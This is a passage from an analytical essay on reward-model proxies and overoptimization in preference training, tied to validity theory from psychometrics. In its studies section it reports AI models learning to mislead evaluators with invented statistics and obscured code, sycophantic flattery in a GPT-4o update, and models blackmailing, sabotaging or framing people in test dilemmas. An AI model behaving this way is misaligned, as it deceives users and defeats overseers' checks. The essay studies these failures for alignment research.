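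Developers can change the proxy as they go. Starting from (2, 2), the system runs out of spare resources at (4, 2). There, giving up a little *x* would free enough resources for about four times as much *y*, so a developer who noticed could switch to rewarding *y* until the trade-off evened out at the best state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, given compactness and some further assumptions, a general version of this process converges on the best possible state. At each step, the developer rewards the attributes that matter most and least to people for the resources they use, while the system holds all the others fixed.

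Neth replies that a developer who could do this would hardly need a proxy. It requires measuring every attribute and knowing how much each matters to the target at every step. Holding the other attributes fixed is no easier if nobody can measure them. A related result holds only if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

Combining several proxies looks more practical. Suppose we average four reward models whose errors are standard normal and independent of the target and of each other. Averaging cuts the variance of the error to a quarter, so the expected target rises from half of the score to four-fifths. But models trained on the same comparisons tend to share errors, which don't average out. Averaging is also a weak defence against heavy tails, because a 1,000-point error in one of the four models still adds 250 points to the average. Using the lowest of the four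 scores would remove that error, unless all four models made the same mistake. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave open how best to combine proxies. No method of combining them restores a feature that they all omit, so if none of the four responds to *y*, training on all four still drives *y* to its minimum.

Developers can also strengthen the drift penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend basing it on χ² instead of KL divergence because χ² rises much more steeply when a model starts giving responses that used to be very rare. In their language-model experiment, the true reward rose from 16.37 to 16.94 with the χ² penalty and to 16.81 with the usual KL penalty, a small difference compared with the variation between training runs. Kwa and colleagues note that developers could also cap the reward, which rules out enormous errors. However, a cap removes any incentive to improve beyond it, so it can introduce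 a different error when very large differences matter.

The least demanding remedy is to stop optimizing the proxy when the target begins to fall. Starting from (3, 3) in Neth's example, we would stop with the target at 6.58, close to the best possible value of 6.64. We would only need to be able to tell whether things were getting better or worse, without defining the target or putting a number on it. Neth considers this plausible but points out that it is often hard to tell, because the effects may come late and the target may fall for reasons unrelated to the proxy. Stopping an AI system also assumes that it will let people switch it off.

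A developer who wants to stop in time therefore needs a second measure that training doesn't optimise and that doesn't share the proxy's faults. New comparisons by the same kind of rater wouldn't work, because raters who preferred a confident wrong date for the Suez Canal would prefer it again. Checking a sample of dates against historical records would show whether accuracy was falling. But this measure won't stay independent if developers use it heavily. If they train 500 versions of a model and release the one that does best on the sample, they have begun to optimise for the sample too.

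### How soon a proxy fails

None of these theorems predicts when a proxy will fail. Kwa and colleagues describe what happens as the score grows without limit, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe what happens once optimization has finished. Neth accepts that the results concern only the long run, and that claims about the short run would need stronger assumptions about how the optimization proceeds. The NeurIPS conference accepted Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), but the meta-review recorded a concern about whether the results applied to real settings.

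The timing can depend on details that hardly affect the evidence for validity. Suppose that target and error are independent and standard normal, apart from the flaw that adds 10 points to a response's score. The proxy's correlation with the target is .69 if the flaw affects one response in 1,000, and .71 if it affects one in a billion. These correlations are too close to distinguish in a validation study of ordinary size. But a developer who generates 1,000 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one will pick a flawed response more than half the time in the first case, and almost never in the second.

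## Observed failures of proxies

Developers can't predict from theory when a proxy will fail, so we have to look at proxies that people have already optimised. In each case, the evidence of failure is only as reliable as the second measure used in place of the target.

### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set out to measure overoptimization precisely. Asking people would have taken too many comparisons, so they replaced people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the *gold* model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels. Then they optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results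 with both that proxy and the gold model.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes *n* responses and the proxy's favourite is the one that counts. They measured the amount of optimization by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. As *d* grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. These curves fitted the gold score well:

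- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score, α sets how fast it rises at first and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so we can work out an example. With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gains are:

| Responses to choose from (n) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
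| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Here the best of 60,000 responses is worse than the best of 10. In general, the best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently and returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to *n* = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly improved on chance. Penalising drift had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. A larger language model gained less from the training but didn't overoptimize more.

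The downturn means that the proxy's errors were not the harmless kind, which are normally distributed and independent of the target. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to responses unlike any the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

However, the gold model is also a reward model. The experiment measured how a copy diverges from its original, and Gao and colleagues say that it leaves out the gap between the gold model's labels and what people intend. It supports line 3 of the argument (that we can't rely on an unvalidated measure for training) only as applied to reward models. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), reported a similar curve with real people, who judged summaries to be better at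 first and then worse as training pushed the reward score up.

### Later measurements of the curve

Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of overoptimization with three such methods, in models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. Overoptimization can therefore occur without a separate reward model, because the comparisons are still a proxy.

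Collecting new comparisons during training helps. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the same total distance *d* into *k* rounds, with a new reward model each time, would add β*d* log *k* to the gold score. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, and keeping all the old comparisons worked much better than using only the latest. But most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth under every design. Some models that overoptimized early never recovered, even with better reward models later. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) recommends combining several reward models, which also reduced overoptimization.

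More data raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score for each proxy grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Over that range, the data grew 500-fold, but the square root of its logarithm grew by only 40%. The plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain. Their theory implies that developers should let the model drift further from its starting point only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They leave testing this with human preferences to future work.

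Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, did use human ratings as the target. They took summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated, gave more weight to those with high proxy scores and checked whether other people's ratings of the reweighted collection went up. For small amounts of optimization,

gain in human rating ≈ A√K + BK

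where K is the KL divergence. This has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, since *d* is the square root of K. A depends on how well the proxy tracks the ratings overall, and B on how good the highest-scoring items are. Two proxies can therefore have the same correlation with human ratings and still produce different gains. Estimates of A and B from 30% of the items predicted the gains on the rest better than A alone did.

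The results cover only weak optimization, up to a K of 0.10, while picking the better of two responses gives a K of 0.19. In a small experiment with actual training, the gain was about half of what the idealised calculation gave, and a reward model did the scoring. We still have no careful study using human judgments of the strong optimization at which Gao and colleagues found the damage.

The shape of the curve also varies. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which, depending on the conditions, the true reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A constant error, like the faulty bathroom scale's, does no harm.

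*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a legal-reasoning model's proxy reward climbed during training while its accuracy on held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model went from right to wrong on 141 of the 320 questions and from wrong to right on only 4. Its answers gained citations and legal jargon, and grew by an average of 86 words. The decline seems to have started early, since accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between the 15th and 45th of 476 steps, while the logged drift was below 0.01. Drift measures from different experiments may not be comparable, but a developer can't assume that a small drift is safe.

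### Wrong answers that persuade people

If a model fools only the reward model, a person who reads its answers can notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training could produce answers that fool the person too. The study used programming problems and questions about long passages because it needed tasks with known correct answers.

Each question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and two possible answers. The model picked one and argued for it. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, students had ten minutes to judge a program, and could run it and write their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

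For the questions, the researchers trained one model with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments and another with one based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare AI responses. They had too little human data on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. Passing these tests correlated with the students' verdicts (.59) almost as strongly as the students' verdicts correlated with each other (.63).

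| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. In the first, evaluators did worse than chance after training. They weren't trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it.

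Wen and colleagues also examined how training had changed the answers. The original model's defenses of wrong answers often contained contradictions, which evaluators noticed. The trained model's defenses were consistent and included made-up statistics that sounded authoritative. Its programs became harder to read, so the students relied on running a few tests, which the faulty programs passed. Each change made approval more likely, although nobody had trained the model to deceive.

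The proxy is the most likely cause of the failure, because the training method worked in a control that rewarded real correctness. The models in that control became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

Three minutes is very little time for a passage that long. Someone with an afternoon would have caught more of the errors, and the correct answers in the dataset came from people without a time limit. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters. But the problem doesn't depend on these conditions, because raters who compare the work of a much stronger model may lack the expertise to check it however long they have. In the Suez Canal example, the trained model might support 1859 with an invented quotation from the opening ceremony.

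### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

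OpenAI published a longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. In it, the company says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

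Before release, the company ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. People seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company's release checks did not test for sycophancy, and it launched the update because users had reacted well. It later called this decision "the wrong call" and promised to block future releases on testers' judgement, even when the test results were good.

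Users preferred the update, so a strict operationalist couldn't call it a failure. OpenAI could, because it had a separate goal, written in its Model Spec, that its models should not be sycophantic. That goal didn't help while nobody measured whether the model met it.

The episode is weaker evidence about causes than an experiment would be. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures for how much each change contributed. It also says that the thumbs signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces part of the company's first statement, in which OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A better definition of preference wouldn't have fixed that, because the fault was in when the company asked for feedback.

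### How people rate flattery

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single exchange with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and to repair it. The paper's 2025 preprint reports that participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more.

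The ratings thus did not reflect the effects on behaviour. Whether those effects were harmful depends on the case, since someone who was in the right has nothing to apologise for. But the result doesn't depend on a theory of helpfulness, because most people who ask for advice about a quarrel would want to know if the adviser made them less likely to mend it.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic AI, a neutral one and a challenging one, then said which they would like to continue with. More than half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

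People like flattery only up to a point, though. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants read critical to extremely sycophantic responses to personal and work conflicts. They rated neutral or affirming responses higher on trust and competence than critical ones, but the ratings fell when the flattery became strong. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with an objective version and two sycophantic ones. The ordinary assistant scored highest on satisfaction and trust (4.41 and 4.26), compared with 3.76 and 3.73 for the objective one.

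These results suggest that training on ratings is likely to push a model towards moderate validation and away from both blunt criticism and blatant flattery. This is less alarming than rewarding flattery without limit, but harder to notice. Participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* were also much more likely to lose confidence after talking to the objective assistant, which is desirable only if they were wrong. They exchanged about the same number of messages with each version, so a developer who used engagement as a second measure would have missed the difference between versions.

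Warning people that a chatbot is sycophantic may correct their ratings of it without reducing its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed how people saw a sycophantic chatbot but not how much it swayed them.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena publicly ranks models using preference comparisons. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, and the site fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes. Developers cite the ranking when they release a model, so they have a reason to aim for a high rank. Wen and colleagues object that the voters are anonymous and untrained and often spend only about a minute on a comparison.

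In 2024 the site's organisers tried to separate style from substance. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Does Style Matter?*, added differences in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages to the formula:

log-odds that A beats B = (score of A − score of B) + effect of the differences in style

Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of about 0.25. Between equally good models, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would therefore win about 56% of the time. After adjusting for style, small models such as GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The adjusted ranking estimates what people would have chosen if the styles had been equal, and its validity depends on the assumption that length has no value of its own.

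Selective publication can also inflate a model's rating. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues report that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and chance moves each rating by about 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average, even when every vote perfectly records what the voter wanted.

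Singh and colleagues also tested how training on the site's data affects a model's scores. They trained one model without any Arena data and another on a mixture that was 70% Arena data. The win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, didn't improve. The site's organisers disputed parts of the paper and said that their policy on private testing was public. That dispute doesn't affect the training experiment, but the result is still hard to interpret, because the model may have become better at the kind of request that Arena users make, which is a real skill that a knowledge test wouldn't measure.

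### Coaching for the test

Psychologists met this problem with coaching for intelligence tests. Cronbach and Meehl describe Harold Gulliksen's distinction between two effects of coaching. If it improves a pupil's intellectual work in school as well as the test score, that counts in the test's favour. If only the score improves, the test has poor validity as a measure of intellectual functioning. Because the score rises in both cases, we have to look at the schoolwork to tell them apart.

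In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) started from a test that puts a model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. The researchers also used a separate set of automated audits to look for misconduct in other situations.

They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in very similar dilemmas, which reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%. But the researchers report that direct training on such dilemmas did not reduce misconduct on the separate audits. They call this kind of training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without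 doing much to reduce it.

Other training carried over to the test. A small set of conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice improved the test result as much as the largest set of dilemmas, which was about 28 times its size. The resulting model also did best on the audits' overall measure of misconduct. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, though neither resembled the test.

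Gulliksen's distinction needs a small change to fit these results. He asked whether a test was valid, but here one test responded to both kinds of coaching, and a rate of 1% meant something different after training on advice than after training on near-copies of the test. Evidence that a test is valid therefore has to cover the kind of training that produced the score.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried using the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF to select training examples, but this worked even worse than the selection that had left misconduct at 15%. They think the preference model was poorly calibrated for such situations. At the time, most of Anthropic's training in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness consisted of ordinary chat. The researchers say this had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat. It stopped being enough when models began to act on their own with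 software tools.

The audits, which AI models carry out, are also a proxy, and they would lose their independence if developers kept using the audit results to choose training methods.

### A well-defined target

Neth's example showed in theory that a proxy can fail even when the target is defined exactly. This has also happened in medicine, with a very clear target: keeping patients alive. In the 1980s doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and doctors prescribed them widely, expecting them to save lives.

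The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats also reduce deaths. Researchers first gave patients the drugs, then randomly assigned only those whose extra beats were suppressed to continue with a drug or take a placebo. Judged by the proxy, treatment had already worked for everyone in the comparison. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports that after ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

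Everyone agreed on what death was and how to count it, and extra heartbeats were a reliable measure that predicted it. The proxy failed because the extra beats and the deaths probably both resulted from a damaged heart, so suppressing the beats left the damage in place. The drugs could also set off fatal rhythms themselves. Gao and colleagues discuss the same pattern in reward models, where a feature such as length may correlate with quality without causing it.

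Having a clear target didn't stop the proxy from failing, but it made the failure easy to establish. The trial was randomised, as OpenAI's A/B test was, loosely speaking, but only the trial measured something other than the proxy. If the doctors had compared only extra heartbeats in the two groups, they would have concluded that the drugs worked.

### Cases where preference training helped

Preference training has also improved models. InstructGPT made up fewer facts than GPT-3, although its reward model had learned only from contractors' rankings. It got worse at some standard tests of reading and translation, but its developers recovered most of the loss by mixing in ordinary text during training. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that preference training raised larger models' scores on almost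 all the standard language tests it covered, but often lowered the scores of smaller models.

These tests don't depend on people's choices, and the improvements are hard to explain if the contractors' choices reflected only a preference for confident prose. The choices must have contained some information about accuracy, but the improvements don't show how much, or whether it would persist under stronger optimization.

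The studies of proxy failure also report successes. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score rose before it fell, so stopping near the peak would have been better than not optimizing at all. Choi and colleagues found real gains in human ratings under mild optimization. Kutasov and colleagues' remark that chat-based RLHF had sufficed for chat is less exact, but they were explaining a failure and had no reason to overstate how well the method worked.

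Most of these results involve moderate optimization, familiar kinds of request, and answers that raters could judge. The failures mostly fall outside one of those limits. Gao and colleagues' experiments used strong optimization, Anthropic's involved unfamiliar situations, and Wen and colleagues' required hard judgements. GPT-4o's flattery is an exception, because its users were making ordinary requests and could easily read the answers.

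### Which results reach print

We can't tell how often proxies fail by counting published cases, because the cases are not a random sample. Researchers studying a failure choose conditions that bring it out. Gao and colleagues switched off the drift penalty in most of their experiments and went as far as picking the best of 60,000 responses, which no ordinary product would do. Wen and colleagues allowed three minutes for a long passage. Such conditions are reasonable for testing whether a failure can happen, but poor for estimating its frequency. A paper showing that a reward model worked as expected would also interest fewer readers.

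Companies have an incentive to publicize successes rather than failures. They announce improved scores when they release a model and seldom publish a training run that went wrong. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update in detail after it had reached the public. If the update had never been released, the expert testers' doubts might have stayed inside the company. Some failures also go unreported because no measure exists that could reveal them. If a model gives slightly worse advice about family quarrels and users rate it more highly, only a study like Cheng and colleagues' would reveal the decline.

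These biases skew the evidence in different directions, and we don't know which is stronger. Experiments with a control group are less affected, because the comparison within a study remains valid however the study came to be published. Cheng and colleagues also registered their experiments in advance, which made it harder to report only the striking results. For products, we have almost no counts of total attempts to compare with the failures. OpenAI's account comes closest, with five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year and one withdrawal.

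## Validity for a stated use without a settled definition

Preference training has mostly helped when the optimization was moderate and the requests were familiar, so a reward model may be good enough for one job and not for another. Most specialists in educational testing would say that validity belongs to a particular use of the scores. Under line 3 of the argument, however, developers can't rely on a measure for training unless somebody can show that it is valid, which assumes that a measure is either valid or not, whatever its use.

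### Tests for a purpose

Three American professional associations take this view in *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The 2014 edition defines validity as how well evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a given purpose. It calls the phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect unless the interpretation and purpose are specified.

Shepard traces this definition partly to civil rights cases. In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power, which had used intelligence tests to choose employees for better jobs. The tests had a discriminatory effect on Black workers, and the company had no evidence that the scores were related to job performance. The tests may have measured intelligence well, but the court held that a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". Shepard similarly argues that an IQ test might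 be good enough for research on how alcohol before birth affects children's thinking, but not for placing children in special education.

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, gives a method for checking such claims. We first write down every inference that leads from a person's answers to a decision about them, and then look for evidence on each one. There are usually four:

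- *Scoring*: the answers deserve the score they got.
- *Generalization*: the person would get a similar score with other questions, on another day or from another marker.
- *Extrapolation*: the score reflects how the person does outside the test.
- *Decision*: acting on the score has the intended effect.

Shepard explains the method with Kane's example of an algebra test that places college students in calculus or a remedial algebra course. The college has to show that calculus requires algebra, that the test covers the right algebra and that the remedial course teaches it. It also has to show that students with high scores wouldn't do better in calculus if they took the remedial course first. Suppose high scorers average 80 in calculus and low scorers 60, so the test predicts grades well. If the remedial course would add 10 points to everyone's grade, the college has no reason to send only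 low scorers to it, and the test is useless for placement.

Kane's approach still requires us to define the claim we are making, because Kane does not count interpretations or uses as valid if they are "not well defined". "Customers who get the higher-scoring reply are less likely to write back" is a well-defined claim, and we can test it without agreeing on what preference is.

### When students study for the test

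The causal account of validity requires that the attribute a test measures exist, and Zhao drops this requirement too. A company might use a customer satisfaction survey to decide which changes to its service will raise profits. If profits rise as the survey's makers promised, Zhao sees no reason to withhold the word "valid" until somebody proves that each customer has a real degree of satisfaction. On this view, we first find out which tests work for their stated uses, then look for theories that explain why. We don't conclude that an attribute exists unless those theories prove powerful enough.

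One argument for this view uses Shepard's example of the MCAT, the medical school entrance exam, which becomes less useful once applicants choose their courses to raise their scores. If validity is a fixed relation between the score and an attribute, either the relation changed or the exam was never valid. Zhao finds both answers unattractive because it is unclear how students' course choices could change the relation, and the earlier evidence that the exam was useful was good. If validity belongs to a use, the exam was valid for selecting one group of applicants and is less valid for selecting another that prepared differently.

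The case is an illustration without figures, but the AAMC, which owns the MCAT, does study how the exam affects what people learn. One question in its *MCAT Validity Research* is whether the newer exam leads more people to study psychology, sociology and biochemistry.

A reward model can lose its validity in the same way when training changes the responses it scores.

Zhao also describes the opposite case, in which people change the world to fit the measure. German foresters worked out how to calculate the timber a forest would yield, and then planted tidier forests that were easier to count, so their calculations fitted the new forests well. Developers could make a similar mistake if they trained an AI to write in a format that raters find easy to judge. Raters would agree more often, and the developers might take this as evidence that they were measuring preference better.

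### Phlogiston and postal codes

Chemists once thought that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston, and they had good evidence for it. Charcoal loses nearly all its weight when it burns, as we would expect if it consisted mostly of phlogiston. Borsboom, Cramer and colleagues (2009), in *The end of construct validity*, object that if validity depends on the strength of the evidence, measures of phlogiston were valid until the theory collapsed, even though phlogiston never existed. Borsboom and Markus (2013), in *Truth and evidence in validity theory*, raise the same objection to Kane's theory, though they suggest ways it could meet the objection. Borsboom and colleagues would say only that an interpretation is true or false, which makes the word "valid" unnecessary.

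One reply is to separate what the chemists believed from what they could predict. Someone who weighed charcoal before and after burning it could claim that it had contained a certain amount of phlogiston, and could also predict that another lump from the same sack would leave about as much ash. The claim about phlogiston was well supported but false, while the prediction about ash was true, and people could rely on it when they needed to know how much ash to clear away.

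The false belief that burning materials release phlogiston caused trouble when chemists turned to metals, which gain weight when heated in air. A rule that has worked for charcoal is little guide to metals unless we know why it worked. Similarly, a developer can check that a reward model picks the better of two replies without settling whether "preference" is one attribute or several, but that question matters more when training produces replies unlike any that people have compared.

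Borsboom (2009) makes a related complaint in a review of *Educational Measurement (4th ed.)*, a standard handbook with a chapter by Kane. Borsboom imagines multiplying a person's year of birth by their height and dividing the result by the square root of their postal code. He is certain that Kane's approach could be made to support some interpretation of this number, but thinks it far-fetched to call the number a measurement.

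A measure without a settled definition may still be good enough for prediction, because the score only has to correlate with the outcome. An insurer might find that a score helps predict claims, since it depends on people's age and where they live. Optimization also requires that the easy ways of raising the score improve the outcome. If the insurer offers a discount for a better score, people can get one by renting a mailbox across town, which won't make them any less likely to claim.

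Even the causal account is too weak a standard for a training objective. Shepard points out that scores on an intelligence test can depend on practice with similar questions as well as on intelligence, and thinks a judgement about validity should cover both causes. Borsboom and colleagues accept that a test may be valid in their sense and still be biased. A reward model biased towards long answers could therefore be valid in their sense.

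Cizek (2016), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, would use "valid" only for the meaning of scores and ask separately whether a use is justified. Shepard replies that we can't judge the meaning without knowing the use. For example, we can't use a "reading" test that covers only phonics and vocabulary to judge whether phonics-only teaching is better than other methods, because the test omits comprehension. A developer could use "valid" in either sense and would still have to establish what the scores mean and whether their use is justified.

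### Theories that data may not revise

Researchers can collect a lot of evidence for a measure without thinking hard about what it is for. Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, find construct validation defensible in theory but complain that psychologists who study well-being rely on statistics and avoid theory. Their main example is PANAS, a popular 20-item mood questionnaire. It asks whether people feel "attentive" and "alert", but not whether they feel joyful or sad. Its makers used factor analysis to shorten a long list of English mood words. Alexandrova and Haybron don't deny that PANAS is useful, but its makers never had to decide which moods matter most to a person's life.

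We can't tell from correlations alone which of two measures of well-being is better, so Alexandrova and Haybron want researchers to also assess *normative validity*, which is how far a measure reflects what is important about the thing it measures.

They criticize construct validation, but a Kane-style validity argument can go wrong in the same way if developers list only claims they already have data for. For reward models, the tempting claim is that the scores agree with held-out comparisons. Shepard advises researchers who can run only one or two studies to test the most important claims instead of the most convenient ones.

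Lange and Grünbaum (2023), in *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising*, doubt that data can settle to everyone's satisfaction what well-being is. Suppose we think students' well-being consists in developing their abilities, and our theory predicts that students who score high on a scale of self-discovery will spend more time with friends, but they spend less. A psychologist might revise the theory, but many moral philosophers would not, because they think we learn what makes a life go well by careful reasoning and not from surveys. Lange and Grünbaum conclude that construct validation can answer only those sceptics who already accept that data may revise theories of well-being.

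Lange and Grünbaum consider two replies to the sceptic and argue that both assume what the sceptic denies. The first is that data should revise only theories about particular groups, such as children or cancer patients. The second is that science progresses by going back and forth between theory and measurement, as physicists did with temperature.

Arguing that a measure is valid for a stated use can avoid some of this dispute. If a shop decides on ethical grounds that its replies must not mislead customers, a survey of what customers like can't refute that decision. Data can still show whether misleading replies get high reward scores. Lange and Grünbaum allow that someone with a fixed theory of well-being may welcome measures based on it, but the data won't persuade people who hold a different theory. That limitation is tolerable for one shop's emails but more serious for an assistant that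 hundreds of millions of people use.

### One reward model, two uses

Suppose the shop has an AI write two drafts of a reply to each customer's email. A reward model trained on the choices of the shop's support staff picks one of them, and the shop sends it. Later the shop considers using the same reward model to train the AI for thousands of steps. In both cases it wants replies that solve the customer's problem and keep to its policies. These are the claims it has to support:

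| Claim | Evidence needed to choose between two drafts | Evidence needed for long training |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring: staff choices follow the shop's guidelines | Experienced staff recheck a sample | The same, plus a search for errors that staff tend to miss |
| Generalization: other staff on other days would choose much the same | Staff repeat some comparisons | The same, including unusual kinds of email |
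| Extrapolation: higher-scoring replies solve more problems | A trial of the reward model's picks against random picks | A trial with replies written after training |
| Survival under optimization: higher scores still mean better replies after training | Very little | Repeated trials as training goes on |

The shop can get evidence for the first two claims cheaply, though its staff will probably disagree sometimes, as OpenAI's contractors did.

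Extrapolation is the weakest step when choosing between drafts, because staff may like a warm, well-written reply that doesn't fix anything. Suppose both drafts would solve the problem in 45% of cases, neither would in 25%, and only one would in the remaining 30%. Picking at random would solve 45 + 15 = 60% of problems. If the reward model picks the draft that works in 74% of the cases where only one does, it would solve 45 + 22 = 67%. But the 74% is how often the better reward model in *DualEval* picked the response that people preferred, and a reward model may be worse at picking the reply that works.

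The shop can find out by sending the reward model's pick to 1,000 customers and a random pick to another 1,000. A seven-point difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The trial needs a rule for counting problems as solved, such as the customer not writing again within a week, but it doesn't need a definition of helpfulness. This rule is a proxy too, since some customers give up, so the shop might phone a few who didn't write again to ask whether their problem was solved.

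Survival under optimization is hardly a concern here. The reward model can only pick from drafts the AI would have written anyway, so no kind of draft can become more than twice as common. Suppose 2% of drafts promise a refund the customer isn't owed, and the reward model always prefers them. About 4% of customers will then get a false promise, which is expensive. If the AI were instead trained with the reward model, it could learn to promise a refund in almost every reply.

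Survival is therefore the least supported assumption for long training, and the shop can't test it in advance because the trial compared replies written before training. Gao and colleagues' curves suggest that some training would help and too much would do harm, but they came from other reward models, so they can't show how much training the shop can do before the replies get worse.

The shop could, however, claim only that the reward model is valid for the next 200 steps of training, then repeat the trial and stop if the trained AI solves fewer problems. Even 200 steps might be too many, since the accuracy of the legal-reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* fell sharply within its first 45 steps. But the shop would discover the damage before it had sent the new replies to many customers.

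Line 3 is reasonable if it means that developers shouldn't rely on a measure for a use nobody has shown it to be valid for. But then line 4, that alignment must wait for a definition, no longer follows. The shop lacks evidence about what its AI will write after training, and a definition of preference would not provide that evidence.

### From a broad concept to a score
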